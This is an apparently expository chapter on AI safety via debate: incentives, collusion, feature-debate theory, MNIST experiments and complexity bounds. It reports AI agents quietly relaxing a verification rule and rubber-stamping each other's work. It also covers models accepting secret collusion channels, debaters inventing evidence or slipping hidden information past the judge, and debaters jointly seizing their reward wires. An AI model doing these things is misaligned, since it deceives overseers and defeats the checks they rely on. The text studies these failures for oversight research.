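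In a single game between AIs that cannot communicate, the incentive to answer without a slant should still prevail. That incentive is weaker if the AIs play repeatedly, because each can slant its answers for as long as the other does. Irving and colleagues argued that memories of past debates would not change the best way to play, but their argument depends on the game being zero-sum. Two copies of one model may also expect to reason alike, so each may treat its own choice as evidence of what the other will do. To guard against a shared slant, the person can ask a third AI to attack some of the answers the first two agree on.

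Debating an AI's answers more often will not deter it from pursuing another purpose if doing so doesn't hurt its chances in the debate. For example, two answers may do equally well in a debate, leaving the AI free to give the one that serves its other purpose. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, 2026) studies the same freedom in how a debater chooses its arguments. In the paper's mathematical model, a debater shifts each of its claims by too little to affect the verdict, but over many rounds these shifts can convey a growing amount of information about a matter the judge never asked about. Checking for discrepancies that persist across several rounds limits this but gives the judge more work. Even with such checks, the right answer can win while the debater uses the debate for something else.

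### Why one debater's gain must be the other's loss

The designer of a debate can also accidentally give the AIs a shared interest through the reward. For example, if both debaters are penalized for an inconclusive debate, a large enough penalty can keep a debater quiet about a flaw.

Suppose Bob notices a fatal but hard-to-explain flaw in Alice's answer. If he keeps quiet, each of them has an even chance of winning, so his expected reward is 0. If he mentions it, he has a 10% chance of confusing the judge and leaving the debate inconclusive. Otherwise, his chance of winning rises to 55%.

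If an inconclusive debate counts as a draw, mentioning the flaw is worth 0.9 × (0.55 − 0.45) = 0.09, so Bob will mention it. If both debaters lose 1 when the debate is inconclusive, mentioning it is worth 0.09 − 0.1 = −0.01, so he will keep quiet. Alice doesn't want the judge to hear about the flaw either.

Rewarding both AIs when both answers seem good causes a similar problem, since each can protect its own reward by not criticizing the other's answer. Kovařík and Carey describe this incentive as "I won't tell on you if you don't tell on me." Whenever the AIs' total reward can change, a debater may have to choose between exposing a flaw and keeping the total high.

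Agents that check each other's work can also become lax without any agreement between them. Luo, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *PROVE*, had two copies of Qwen3.6-27B, an open-weight model, work through ten rounds of tasks. In each round, each agent solved a task and then accepted or rejected its partner's work. The rules allowed it to accept only after receiving a complete log of that work, but messages were too short to carry the log, so it was required to reject every time. However, both agents received points whenever either one correctly judged whether its partner's work was right. The work was right in 87% of cases, so an agent that followed the rules was repeatedly told that its verdict was wrong.

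The agents never accepted each other's work in the first round. Over all ten rounds, both accepted the other's work 65% of the time, although neither had seen the evidence. Many relaxed the rule in notes to themselves before they began to break it. Their weights did not change, so this also shows that models can adapt to rewards they only read about.

The shared reward was only one cause. The verdict itself earned an agent 8.7 points on average if it accepted and 1.3 if it rejected, so even an agent with no interest in its partner's success would do better by accepting. Still, unlike debaters in a zero-sum game, neither agent could gain by showing that the other was wrong. Luo and colleagues almost eliminated the behaviour by training the agents with rewards that depended on whether they had the evidence.

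Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, prove that a zero-sum reward does not by itself guarantee informative arguments. If the judge ignores the debaters' arguments, the debaters have no reason to make them informative, and if the arguments are uninformative, the judge is right to ignore them. This is an equilibrium whatever the truth is. If AIs were choosing which answer to give, the answer the judge found most plausible before the debate would win.

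Chen and colleagues also compared ways of using two models to find errors in another model's work. They scored each method mainly on how many of the errors it caught. In four of six pairings, competing debaters scored 14 to 45 points lower than the better of the two models working alone. The debaters invented evidence and made overconfident claims. Pairs told to supply missing evidence and concede good points scored higher, on average, than the better model alone.

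This is good evidence for collaboration between models that follow such instructions. But Chen and colleagues prompted their debaters rather than rewarding them, so the experiment does not show what an AI would do to win a reward. In their theory, collaborating debaters are rewarded whenever they give the judge information about the right answer. A person who does not know the right answer cannot give that reward. The zero-sum rule is meant for AIs that may not try to help, and it requires only a verdict from the judge.

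### Cooperation against the judge

Even with a zero-sum reward, the debaters may learn goals that aren't exactly opposed. Suppose the judge presses a button only if Alice wins. Alice's learned goal might be to get the button pressed, while Bob's might be to keep current out of the wire behind it. Exactly one of these goals was met in every training debate. But the debaters could now persuade the judge to cut the wire and then press the button, which would achieve both goals.

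Two AIs that want the same kind of thing could still make such a plan. Suppose each wants a high voltage in its own reward wire. The rules of the debate are zero-sum, but both voltages can be high at once, so the AIs can work together to persuade the judge to connect both wires to a power supply.

One reply is that a single powerful AI might also seize control of its reward, so this problem is not specific to debate. The designer has to prevent it in either case and should not rely on the opponent to do so. Once the debaters are trying only to win the verdict through argument, the opponent has a more limited job. It has a reason to expose a manipulative argument and no reason to help persuade the judge to reward both sides. Even then, the designer still has to make sure that the winning arguments are true and useful.

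Different beliefs can also lead opponents to cooperate. If Bob thinks a sweet is chocolate and Alice, who hates him, thinks it is poison, both will want him to eat it. Two debaters might steer the judge towards deciding the debate by an irrelevant measurement because each is 90% sure that the result will favour its side. One of them must be wrong, but both prefer this bet to an honest argument that each has an even chance of winning.

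Using two copies of the same model removes most disagreements of this kind and gives the debaters equal skill. Equal skill may not be enough, since some false claims are easier to defend than to refute. Copies are also likely to share a slant, which made cooperation attractive in the prisoner's dilemma.

Current models are often willing to cooperate secretly. Zeng and Rudzicz offered each model a private channel to one other player in Liar's Bar, a four-player bluffing game, and told it that the channel was unfair to the rest. Ten of the twelve models accepted at least 98% of the time. The other two, Qwen2.5-72B and Claude Sonnet 4.5, refused, but they often accepted when the channel was described neutrally, with no mention of unfairness. Partners can gain at the other players' expense by not challenging each other's bluffs. A debate has only two players, so they cannot both gain reward in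 this way. To collude, they would need a shared interest outside the game, and a private channel would make it easier to act on one.

Debaters with opposite slants might keep each other in check. Bergemann and colleagues analyse two agents that each choose a number, such as an estimate of a cost. The person wants both numbers to be accurate, but each agent prefers one that is too high or too low. Penalizing disagreement is not enough, because the agents could agree on a wrong number. If the person knows how the two slants are related, they can infer both from the gap between the estimates and correct for them with a more elaborate reward. For example, if one agent wants its estimate to be 10 too high and the other wants its estimate to be 10 too low, one version of this reward leaves each estimate off by only 1. The person needs to know that the slants are opposite and equal, but not how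 large they are or which agent wants the higher number. Bergemann and colleagues leave open how to set the rewards when the two slants have no known relation.

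## When is the most persuasive answer the true one?

An AI does best in a debate by giving the answer most likely to persuade the judge. Kovařík and Carey studied when that answer is also true, using a simplified game that they call feature debate. A wrong answer can win this game even though the debaters know everything and never lie, and the judge calculates probabilities correctly.

### A debate made of true facts

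In feature debate, the world is a list of facts called features, each with a value between 0 and 1. The answer to a question is also a number between 0 and 1, and it depends on some of the features. For example, the question might be whether a machine will start, which requires all its parts to be sound. Each part is a feature with the value 1 if sound and 0 if faulty. The right answer is 1 if the machine will start and 0 if it won't. Debaters may also give answers in between, such as 0.8 for an 80% chance that the machine will start.

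Alice and Bob know every feature. They choose their answers, and a random draw decides who speaks first. They then take turns, each revealing one new feature per round, even an irrelevant one such as the colour of the machine's paint. The judge has patience for only 2N features, so the debate ends after N rounds. Kovařík and Carey leave lies out of the model because the judge can check one feature. If Bob called a working part faulty, Alice could point this out, and the judge could check the part and penalize him.

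The judge begins with the correct probability of each possible world and updates it by Bayes' rule after every fact. The final belief is the answer the judge expects on average, given the facts revealed. It determines the reward:

Alice's reward = |final belief − Bob's answer| − |final belief − Alice's answer|

The bars stand for distance. If the judge's final belief is 0.7, Alice answered 0.8 and Bob answered 0.4, then Alice is off by 0.1 and Bob by 0.3, so Alice gains 0.2 and Bob loses 0.2. The formula does not contain the true answer, so a debater gains by being closer than the opponent to the judge's final belief.

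The debater with the higher answer therefore tries to raise the judge's belief, and the other tries to lower it. The result can depend on who speaks last, because that debater can pick a fact knowing that nobody will reply. With perfect play, the belief ends at its lower value if the debater pushing it down speaks last, and at its higher value if the other debater does. Kovařík and Carey prove that the optimal answers are exactly those from the lower value to the higher one. If one debater answers inside this interval and the other answers outside it, the one outside loses, on average, an amount equal to the distance between their answer and the interval.

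For example, a hallway light with two switches is on when exactly one switch is up. The judge thinks each switch has a 10% chance of being up, so the light has an 18% chance of being on. In fact both switches are up, so the light is off and the right answer is 0. If a debater reveals that one switch is up, the judge's belief that the light is on jumps to 90%, because the other switch is probably down. Revealing the other switch brings it to 0.

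Suppose the debate lasts one round, and Alice wants the belief to be high while Bob wants it to be low. If Alice speaks first, she says something irrelevant, because revealing one switch would let Bob reveal the other. Bob also says something irrelevant, and the belief stays at 18%. If Bob speaks first, Alice can always bring the belief to 90% by revealing a switch if he has not, or saying something irrelevant if he has. The optimal answers therefore range from 18% to 90%, and the true answer lies outside that range.

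### How many rounds are enough

With two rounds, either debater could reveal both switches, so the right answer would be the only optimal one. More generally, if the answer depends on at most N features, N rounds are enough to make the debate truth-promoting, because either debater can reveal every relevant feature whatever the other does.

The guarantee fails if the answer depends on even one more feature. Kovařík and Carey prove that with N + 1 relevant features, the error can be as large as 1, the maximum. In their example, each feature can take any value between 0 and 1, and the answer is 1 only if all N + 1 features are exactly 1. The judge considers this so improbable that it still puts the answer at 0 after N features are confirmed to be 1, so the debater arguing for 0 only has to not reveal the last one. Kovařík and Carey also give a question on which the average error is 1/2.

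Most practical questions involve more considerations than a judge has time to hear, so whether a short debate works depends on the kind of question.

### True facts that mislead

Suppose the machine has ten parts, the debate lasts two rounds, and the judge thinks each part is equally likely to be sound or faulty. All ten are sound. Alice reveals two sound parts, while Bob gives only irrelevant facts, such as the serial number. The judge still knows nothing about the other eight parts, so their final estimate of the chance that the machine will start is (1/2)⁸ = 1/256, or about 0.4%. The right answer is 1, but both AIs would answer 1/256, even though they know the machine will start.

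Kovařík and Carey call such questions unfair because one side needs a longer argument than the other. Alice needs ten facts to prove that the machine works, whereas Bob needs only one faulty part to prove that it doesn't. If the judge's probabilities are right, the debate rarely fails, since only one machine in 1,024 has ten sound parts. In every other case, Bob reveals a faulty part and the judge reaches the right answer. But Kovařík and Carey point out that a biased judge could make such failures common. If the factory rarely makes a faulty part and the judge doesn't know this, the judge will wrongly reject most of its machines.

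An "exclusive-or" question, whose answer depends on whether a count is odd or even, causes a different problem. Suppose a light has ten switches and is on when an odd number of them are up. If the judge thinks each switch is equally likely to be up or down, the judge will think the light is equally likely to be on or off until all ten positions are known. The judge's belief therefore stays at 1/2 throughout a two-round debate, and both AIs answer 1/2. Nine rounds leave time for 18 facts, but each debater can reveal only nine, so one who answers 1/2 and never mentions a switch could still beat one who gives the right answer. The right answer wins only if one debater can reveal all ten switches alone.

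This error does not depend on an unusual world, because 1/2 is wrong however the switches are set. It may do less harm than the error about the machine, since the judge ends up undecided instead of 99.6% sure of something false. But the judge can also become confident if the switches are usually down. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being up, but all ten happen to be up. As the debaters reveal four of them, the judge's belief that the light is on goes to 92%, then 7%, then 93%, then 6%. The judge is confident each time, and the outcome depends on when the debate stops.

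A debater can also use distracting evidence, a true fact that looks damaging until someone explains it. Suppose a machine has only two parts, both sound, so Alice could normally prove in two rounds that it works. The machine's log also records two alarms, both from safety drills that are documented elsewhere. Alarms are so rare that the judge does not consider them until someone mentions one, and an alarm almost always means that a machine is broken. Bob reveals one alarm in each round, and each time Alice has to respond by revealing the drill that caused it. She has no turns left to show that the parts are sound, so the judge ends with a 1/4 probability that the machine works. If she had shown the parts instead of the drills, the judge would have been almost certain that the machine was broken.

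The alarms work because they make the answer depend on more facts. Bob's advantage grows if each alarm takes several facts to explain. Kovařík and Carey show that he could then make Alice spend many rounds answering one argument.

### When each fact counts separately

Debate does better on questions where the debaters can weigh pros and cons independently. An approximate example is whether a used car is reliable. Independence here means that among reliable cars, those with a good service record are no more likely than the rest to have good tyres, and the same is true among unreliable cars. Each fact then raises or lowers the odds that the car is reliable by a fixed factor, whatever else the judge has heard.

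Suppose the odds that the car is reliable start at 1 to 1. Four facts in its favour multiply the odds by 8, 4, 2 and 2, and two facts against it divide them by 4 and 2. All six facts give odds of 16 to 1, or 94%. In a two-round debate, each side uses its two strongest facts, which gives odds of (8 × 4)/(4 × 2) = 4 to 1, or 80%. The speaking order makes no difference, so 80% is the only optimal answer. It differs from the true answer of 94% only because two rounds leave no time for the two weakest facts in the car's favour.

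The judge of a short debate can still pick the wrong side if one debater has a few strong facts and the other has many weak ones. Suppose ten facts each double the odds in the car's favour and two each divide them by 8. All twelve together also give odds of 16 to 1 for the car. But after two rounds the judge has heard only two of the facts that double the odds and both that divide them, so the odds are 16 to 1 against the car.

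The judge can at least see this danger. If both sides start with their strongest facts, each fact that the car's defender has not mentioned can at most double the odds. If the judge knows that twelve facts are relevant, and so that eight remain, eight doublings would turn odds of 1 to 16 into 16 to 1. The judge can use the same kind of calculation to decide whether to end a debate early. A debater whose last fact doubled the odds can multiply them by at most 8 in three more turns, so the judge can stop if that is not enough to change the winner.

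Kovařík and Carey found another favourable case, in which some features matter much more than others, so the judge can get close to the truth long before learning every fact. Suppose the most important feature can change the answer by at most 1/2, the next by at most 1/4, and so on. Each argument reveals one binary digit of a feature, which halves the range its value could lie in. By the calculation in their proof, the error is at most about 0.19 after 10 rounds and 0.06 after 21.

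### Swapping the speaking order

Suppose Alice answers 80% and Bob answers 20% in the one-round debate about the hallway light with two switches. The judge ends at 90% if Alice speaks second and at 18% if Bob does. The second speaker wins 0.6 either way, which is a last-mover advantage. When both answers are optimal, the second speaker's reward is always the difference between the two answers.

Because of the last-mover advantage, a person should distrust a debate if reversing the speaking order changes the rewards a lot. A large change means that the interval of optimal answers is wide, so some optimal answer must be far from the truth. Even if the truth lies exactly in the middle, the answers at the ends are wrong by half the interval's width. For the light, the interval is 0.72 wide, so some optimal answer is wrong by at least 0.36, and the error can be as large as 0.9.

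A small change is not reassuring, though. In the debate about the ten-part machine, the judge ends at 1/256 whoever speaks first. The test also works only when the debaters give different answers, because debaters who agree both receive 0 in either order.

Order can matter for reasons that feature debate leaves out. Kovařík and Carey mention that people may give too much weight to what they hear first, which would favour the first speaker. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues note in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) that an early theory of a legal case may prevail even when later evidence should change the assessment.

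A judge reading a transcript may also favour an argument because of where it appears on the page. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, guarded against this by preparing each debate with the arguments in both orders. Their debaters wrote at the same time in each round, so neither could respond to the other's argument from that round.

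When AI debaters take turns, the second speaker seems to benefit, as in the model. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) found this advantage when it compared turn-taking with simultaneous arguments. Writing simultaneously can remove the advantage, but whoever runs the debate still needs to swap the order in which the judge reads the arguments.

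### What a better judge could infer

The judge in feature debate treats the revealed facts as if nobody had chosen them. This assumption matters a great deal for the ten-part machine. Suppose the judge instead knew that Bob had inspected every part and would reveal a faulty one if he could. If Bob then talked about the paint, the judge could conclude that no part was faulty and the machine would start. What a debater leaves out is less informative in the question about ten switches, since no single switch favours either side.

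Economists studied such inferences long before AI debate. In *Debates and Decisions*, Glazer and Rubinstein (2001) imagined a listener who must decide which of two debaters has the majority of five equally important points but has time to hear only two. The points can fall in 32 ways. If one debater speaks and any two favourable points are enough to win, the listener decides wrongly in 10 of them. The best rule for a single speaker, which accepts only certain pairs of points, reduces the errors to 4. The best rule leaves 3 errors when one side speaks and the other replies, and 5 when both sides argue simultaneously.

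The best rule for replies depends on which point the other side has just made. If the first speaker cites point 1, for instance, the second wins only by citing point 2. Citing any other point amounts to admitting that point 2 favours the opponent. Glazer and Rubinstein suggest that people already reason a little like this. They asked 38 students to counter the claim that education had declined in Bangkok by citing an improvement in Manila, Cairo, Brussels or Mexico City. Half chose Manila, although all four cities were equally relevant to a claim about the world's capitals. When another 62 students had to counter a claim about Amsterdam instead, 78% chose Brussels.

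To draw such conclusions, a judge needs to know what the debaters know and want. In *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, Milgrom and Roberts (1986) found that a sophisticated, well-informed decision-maker may obtain all the relevant facts without competition between advisers. Competition is not generally enough for a decision-maker who is unsophisticated or poorly informed, although it can help if the advisers' interests are sufficiently opposed. Alice's and Bob's interests are completely opposed, but their debate about the machine still fails because the judge stops listening after four facts.

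The rules can sometimes compensate for a naive judge. Cao and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Disclosure and the Design of Attention*, analyse an audience that averages the evidence it sees. In their example, one fifth of all observations are 9 and the rest are 4, so the true average is 5. One advocate wants a high figure and shows only 9s, while the other shows only 4s. If the audience sees equal numbers of each, its estimate is 6.5. Feature debate has a similar weakness, because each side gets the same number of turns however little evidence it has.

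Their remedy gives both advocates equal space but reserves a place for each observation before anyone knows its value. If an advocate withholds an observation, its place stays empty. The advocate for a high figure can then fill only a fifth of the reserved places and the opponent can fill four fifths. With enough observations, the average of what the audience sees approaches 5. This works only if someone can list the relevant evidence in advance, and it fails if advocates can transfer unused space to their favourite items.

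Feature debate also leaves out claims that cover many facts at once. If Alice could say "all ten parts are sound", Bob would have to name a faulty one, and the judge would need to check only that part. She could likewise state the positions of all ten switches and challenge Bob to find a mistake. Glazer and Rubinstein note that their puzzle disappears if the first speaker lists three favourable points and the second wins only by refuting one, because the listener then never errs. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that a judge may need only about log *n* checks for an answer that depends on *n* bits of data. Kovařík and Carey expected claims that cover many facts to be critical to the success of debate, so their examples of failure apply mainly to debates in which each argument states a single fact.

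### Early experiments with images

In 2018 Irving and colleagues tested a game much like feature debate on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. The features were pixels. Two programs saw the whole image, and one argued for the right digit while the other argued for a wrong one. They took turns revealing one pixel from the written strokes, up to a total of four or six. The judge, a small neural network, saw only those pixels and chose the digit that fitted them better. Irving and colleagues had trained it on randomly chosen pixels, so it could not allow for the debaters choosing which pixels to reveal.

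The debaters chose each pixel by trying out 10,000 continuations and checking how the judge would respond. They did not learn from experience. In one version, the liar had to name a wrong digit at the start and defend it. Irving and colleagues tried all nine wrong digits for each image and counted a win for the honest debater only if it beat all nine. In the other version, the liar won if the judge chose any wrong digit, so it could switch to a different wrong digit during the game. The table shows how often the judge chose the right digit.

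| | Four pixels | Six pixels |
|---|---|---|
| Random pixels, no debate | 48.2% | 59.4% |
| Liar may change its story, honest debater first | 51.0% | 67.4% |
| Liar may change its story, honest debater second | 68.4% | 81.5% |
| Liar names a digit, honest debater first | 83.8% | 87.4% |
| Liar names a digit, honest debater second | 86.7% | 90.4% |

Averaged over both orders, debate with a named digit raised accuracy over random pixels from 48.2% to 85.2% with four pixels and from 59.4% to 88.9% with six. Part of this gain comes from narrowing the judge's choice to two digits. When the liar could change the digit it claimed, the judge chose among all ten, as it did with random pixels, and average accuracy rose to 59.7% with four pixels and 74.4% with six. This smaller gain comes entirely from the choice of pixels.

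The second speaker had an advantage in every version. Irving and colleagues explain that if the first speaker has a winning plan, the second can use it too and ignore the first speaker's moves. The advantage was only about 3 percentage points when the liar had to name a digit, but 14 to 17 points when it could change its story. Debates that depended more on speaking order were also less accurate, as the order-swapping test would predict.

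The liar won mostly on a few digits. It found it especially easy to pass off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, because the false digit contains most of the true one's strokes and adds another. An honest debater could have won by showing that the extra stroke was missing, but the rules did not let it reveal an empty pixel. Like the debate about the machine, this was an unfair question. A rule about which facts debaters may reveal can therefore favour one side.

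In 2019 researchers repeated the experiment and got similar results. They also found that the honest debater won more often in debates of ten pixels and somewhat less often on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing. The clothing fills more of each picture, so debaters have roughly ten times as many pixels to choose from at each move. The researchers also used the debates to train a classifier.

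The researchers' main new finding was that the last-mover advantage was very large when the debaters examined few continuations, but mostly disappeared when they examined many. The researchers suspected that the second speaker benefited mainly from having fewer moves to look ahead, which matters less to a strong debater. If so, a large difference between the two speaking orders may be a sign of weak debaters instead of a bad question, and it is worth repeating the debate with stronger debaters before giving up on the question. The evidence is limited, since the researchers tested the strongest debaters on only 100 images. They also assigned the honest role in advance, so the win rates do not measure how often debaters free to choose an answer would pick the right one.

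## How much can a judge check by refereeing a debate?

When a debater can make one claim about many facts, the judge only has to check the fact that the opponent disputes. Complexity theory, the study of how much time and memory problems require, shows that in principle a judge who checks one small step can referee a debate about a calculation far too long for anyone to repeat.

### Adding moves to the game

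For their proof, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time computer program, meaning one whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length, such as its square or cube. They then asked which problems the program could settle as the debaters made more moves.

With no moves, the program has to find the answer alone. The problems it can solve this way form the class P.

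Alice can show the judge a solution in one move. Suppose a school wants to know whether it can fit its exams into ten sessions so that no pupil has two at once. There may be too many timetables to try them all, but if Alice produces one that works, the judge only has to check each pupil's exams for clashes. NP is the class of problems for which a judge can quickly check a proof that the answer is yes.

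With two moves, Bob can reply to Alice. Suppose a school has 60 teachers and wants a timetable that still works if any ten of them are ill. There are about 75 billion ways to choose ten teachers, so the judge cannot check a timetable against all of them. Instead, Alice proposes a timetable and Bob names the ten absences that would disrupt it most. The judge checks only that case, because a timetable that works in the worst case also works in the others.

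The school's question has the form "is there a timetable such that, for every group of ten absent teachers, the exams can go ahead?" Alice chooses the timetable ("there is") and Bob chooses the absent teachers ("for every"). Each further move adds another of these phrases. If the number of moves can grow with the length of the question, debate can settle every problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. One example is finding the best move in a game of Go with a limited number of turns. The proof is short because every PSPACE problem can be written as a chain of alternating moves, by a textbook theorem.

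### Following one false claim to its source

A debate follows a single path through the tree of possible moves. Irving and colleagues show why one path can be enough with an example about counting primes. Suppose Alice claims there are 26 primes up to 100, when there are 25. The judge can add and can test whether one number is prime, but has no time to count them all. Alice has to split the range in two and give a count for each part. Bob picks the part he disputes, Alice splits that, and they continue until one number is left.

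| Range in dispute | Alice's count | True count |
|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | 26 | 25 |
| 1–50 | 16 | 15 |
| 26–50 | 7 | 6 |
| 38–50 | 4 | 3 |
| 45–50 | 2 | 1 |
| 48–50 | 1 | 0 |
| 48–49 | 1 | 0 |
| 49 | 1 | 0 |

The judge finds that 49 is 7 × 7, so Alice loses. Checking this one number settles the whole count because her two counts always have to add up to the total she is defending. If that total is too high, at least one of the counts is too high as well, though she can choose where to put the error. If her first total had been right, she could have given true counts every time, and Bob would have had no false claim to follow.

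Doubling the range adds only one round, so a billion numbers take 30 rounds. But the verdict is reliable only if both sides play well. If Bob had disputed the range from 51 to 100, where Alice's count of 10 was correct, she would have won with a false total.

The same method works for a simulation of a physical process. Alice describes the final state and the state halfway through, and Bob says which half contains the error. The method fails if the process involves chance. Alice could claim that a simulated coin came up heads a thousand times in a row, and Bob could not point to a faulty step, because heads is a plausible result for each toss. Irving and colleagues left this problem open.

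They also called these results "analogies only", because they did not expect practical AI systems to solve every problem in PSPACE. They used the analogies to argue that the judge's limits need not restrict what the debaters can do.

### Cross-examination

Halving takes many rounds, and in each round the judge has to read a description of the calculation so far. Cross-examination avoids this. Alice writes out the whole calculation, Bob points to one step, and the judge checks only that step.

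Suppose Alice adds up a bill for 4, 7, 6, 5 and 8:

1. 4 + 7 = 11
2. 11 + 6 = 18
3. 18 + 5 = 23
4. 23 + 8 = 31

Bob points to line 2, and the judge sees that 11 + 6 is 17. Lines 3 and 4 also give wrong totals, but each follows correctly from the line before, so Bob would lose if he pointed to either of them. If every line follows from the earlier ones, the final total is right, so a wrong total means that at least one line doesn't follow. Bob can find that line by doing the sum himself.

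Some calculations are too long to write out. *Writeup*, an account by Barnes, Christiano and colleagues of research at OpenAI in 2019, describes cross-examination, in which each debater can question copies of the other. The copies cannot communicate. If Bob asks copies of Alice about particular lines of a calculation, they have to answer as if she had written it down in advance. Otherwise they will contradict one another, and Bob can show the judge the contradiction. Copying an AI is easy, since one can run the same model again without the later part of the debate. In theory, cross-examination extends the problems that debate can settle from PSPACE to NEXP, a class that includes problems whose proofs are exponentially long.

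### Twenty-three bits for a million gates

In *Debate is efficient with your time*, Brown-Cohen and colleagues ask how little of a debate the judge has to read. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits the judge can read, from the question's data and the debate together, and still always reach the right verdict when the honest debater plays perfectly.

Their main tool is cross-examination of a circuit. A circuit consists of gates, each of which takes two bits and produces one. An AND gate, for example, produces 1 only if both its inputs are 1. Suppose a circuit has a million gates and everyone knows how they connect. The debate then goes as follows:

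1. Alice writes down the output of every gate, which takes a million bits.
2. Bob names a gate whose output does not follow from its inputs. This takes 20 bits, because 20 bits can distinguish 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 gates.
3. The judge reads Bob's 20 bits, then the output that Alice gave for that gate and the values of its two inputs.

The judge reads 20 + 3 = 23 bits. In general, the judge reads at most log₂(number of gates) + 3 bits, which is about 33 for a circuit with a billion gates.

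If the answer depends on every bit of a million-bit question, the judge also needs to read at least 20 bits. A judge who reads only 19, choosing each one based on those before, has at most 2¹⁹ − 1 = 524,287 places to look, so some bits of the question would never affect the verdict. Letting the judge choose places at random lowers this minimum by no more than about three bits.

The main theorem of Brown-Cohen and colleagues concerns questions of any length *n*:

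PSPACE/poly = the problems with a debate query complexity of O(log *n*)

O(log *n*) means at most some fixed multiple of log *n*. PSPACE/poly is PSPACE with the help of a note of polynomial length that is the same for all questions of a given length. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that a judge can decide such problems by reading only O(log *n*) bits. They do this by applying cross-examination to the judge's own work. The debaters hold an ordinary debate, Alice writes out the calculation that the judge would have used to decide it, and Bob points to an error in that calculation. Conversely, any problem that a judge can decide by reading so few bits is in PSPACE/poly, because the judge can look in only a limited number of places. The debaters can leave out everything else, and a table of where the judge looks next fits in the note.

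A judge needs at least about 20 queries for a million-bit question, and a hard problem can take several times as many. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that about 20 are enough however complex the problem, but if the judge's work in the ordinary debate needs a circuit of *n*³ gates, the bound is 3 × 20 + 3 = 63 bits. That is still tiny, though it counts only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write out the calculation, and Bob has to find the error in it.

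### Human judgment as a black box

Circuits follow fixed rules, but many steps in a real argument call for human judgment, such as whether a clause in a contract is clear. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) adds human judgment to the theory as an oracle, which answers yes-or-no questions but whose workings nobody can inspect. The debaters use what they learned in training to predict what people would say. The judge asks real people, so only the judge's queries take up human time.

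Competition between two debaters makes efficient checking possible even when some steps of a calculation come from a black box. Computer scientists proved in the early 1990s that one untrusted AI, without an opponent, could convince a fast judge of any correct answer in PSPACE. But their method needs access to the exact rules of the calculation, so it can fail when a black box hides some of them.

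A debate is doubly efficient if it requires little work from both the honest debater and the judge. For a calculation of *T* steps, the honest debater should need only about *T* log *T* steps, little more than solving the problem directly, and the number of human judgments should not grow with *T*. The honest debater must also be able to beat an opponent with unlimited computing power. This requirement makes precise the claim that refuting a lie is easier than telling one.

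If people always gave the same answer to the same question, cross-examination would meet all these conditions. For a contract with 10,000 clauses, Alice would predict people's verdict on each clause, and Bob would name one prediction he thought was wrong. The judge would ask people about only that clause.

But people disagree, so Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras let the oracle answer yes with some probability. In their example, Alice reviews the research on whether caffeine helps college students learn, and leaves out one study because of a clear flaw in its method. She has to state how likely a person is to agree that the flaw is there, say 75%. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

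If Bob does not dispute the figure, the debate needs an answer to continue, and Alice must not be able to choose it. She and Bob each pick a random number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. They add the numbers and drop any whole part, so 0.62 and 0.75 give 0.37. The answer is yes if the result is no more than the undisputed figure of 0.75. As long as one of them picks at random, the other cannot influence the result. This also solves the problem of the simulated coin, because Alice no longer chooses how it lands.

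With these rules, the honest side wins at least 60% of the time. Repeating the debate makes the result more reliable. The majority verdict of 101 independent repeats would be right about 98% of the time.

### When small errors add up

Bob cannot dispute a prediction that is only slightly wrong, because the judge would need an enormous number of people to detect the error. But many such errors can add up to change the answer. Suppose a plan goes ahead only if people approve all 100 of its steps, and they are certain to approve each one. If the predicted chance of approval were 99% per step, the plan's predicted chance of going ahead would be 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 37%, which is 63 percentage points too low.

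The guarantee therefore depends on a stability condition. A calculation is *K*-Lipschitz if changing the oracle's probabilities by at most some amount changes the probability of the final answer by less than *K* times that amount. For the plan with 100 steps, *K* has to be about 100. If the decision instead depended on people's verdict on one randomly chosen step, an error of one percentage point per step would change the result by only one percentage point, and *K* could be just above 1.

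The number of human judgments grows with *K*², so debate saves effort only if *K* is well below the square root of the number of steps. For the 100-step plan, *K*² is 10,000, so it would be easier to ask people about every step.

Even a stable calculation can take a lot of work to check. In the published protocol, when *K* is 1, Alice's prediction has to be within 1/600 of the share of people who agree. In the caffeine example, that means a share between about 74.8% and 75.2%. The judge would have to collect roughly 20 million answers, according to the protocol's formula. The theorem guarantees only that this number does not grow with the length of the calculation. A more efficient protocol might need far fewer answers, but this one is not usable with human judges.

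Li, Xun and colleagues (2026) make stability a rule of the debate in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*. Suppose Alice defends a statistical method by claiming that most of 99 published papers support it. If she says that 66 do, when in fact most of the 99 do not, at least 17 of her 66 claims are false, and Bob has a better than one-in-four chance of finding a false one by picking at random. If she says that only 50 do, one false claim is enough to overturn the majority, and Bob's chance could be as low as 1 in 50. Under the proposed rules, Bob can win immediately by showing that Alice's argument is too sensitive to such errors.

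If each claim about a paper rests on 99 smaller claims, and each of those on 99 more, there are about 970,000 claims at the bottom. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of success at each of the three levels, he reaches a false claim once in 64 attempts on average. About 300 attempts, each ending in one human judgment, would expose a false answer 99% of the time. Li and colleagues prove that no method can do much better on such a problem if it treats human judgment as a black box.

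### What the debaters have to be able to do

The PSPACE proof assumes that Bob can always tell which half of a claim is false. He can easily do this for a count of the primes up to 100, but if the limit were a number with a thousand digits, neither debater could count the primes in either half, so Bob would have to guess. Li and colleagues point out that finding the false part of an argument may take far more computation than writing the argument. A debater could then use an obfuscated argument, which is false but too long for either side to find the flaw.

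Doubly-efficient debate assumes less about the honest debater. It covers problems that have a complete argument people could check with enough patience, and the honest debater only has to work through that argument. It does not cover an AI that reaches a correct answer in a way nobody could write out for people to check. It also assumes that both debaters can accurately predict human judgments on every question that comes up.

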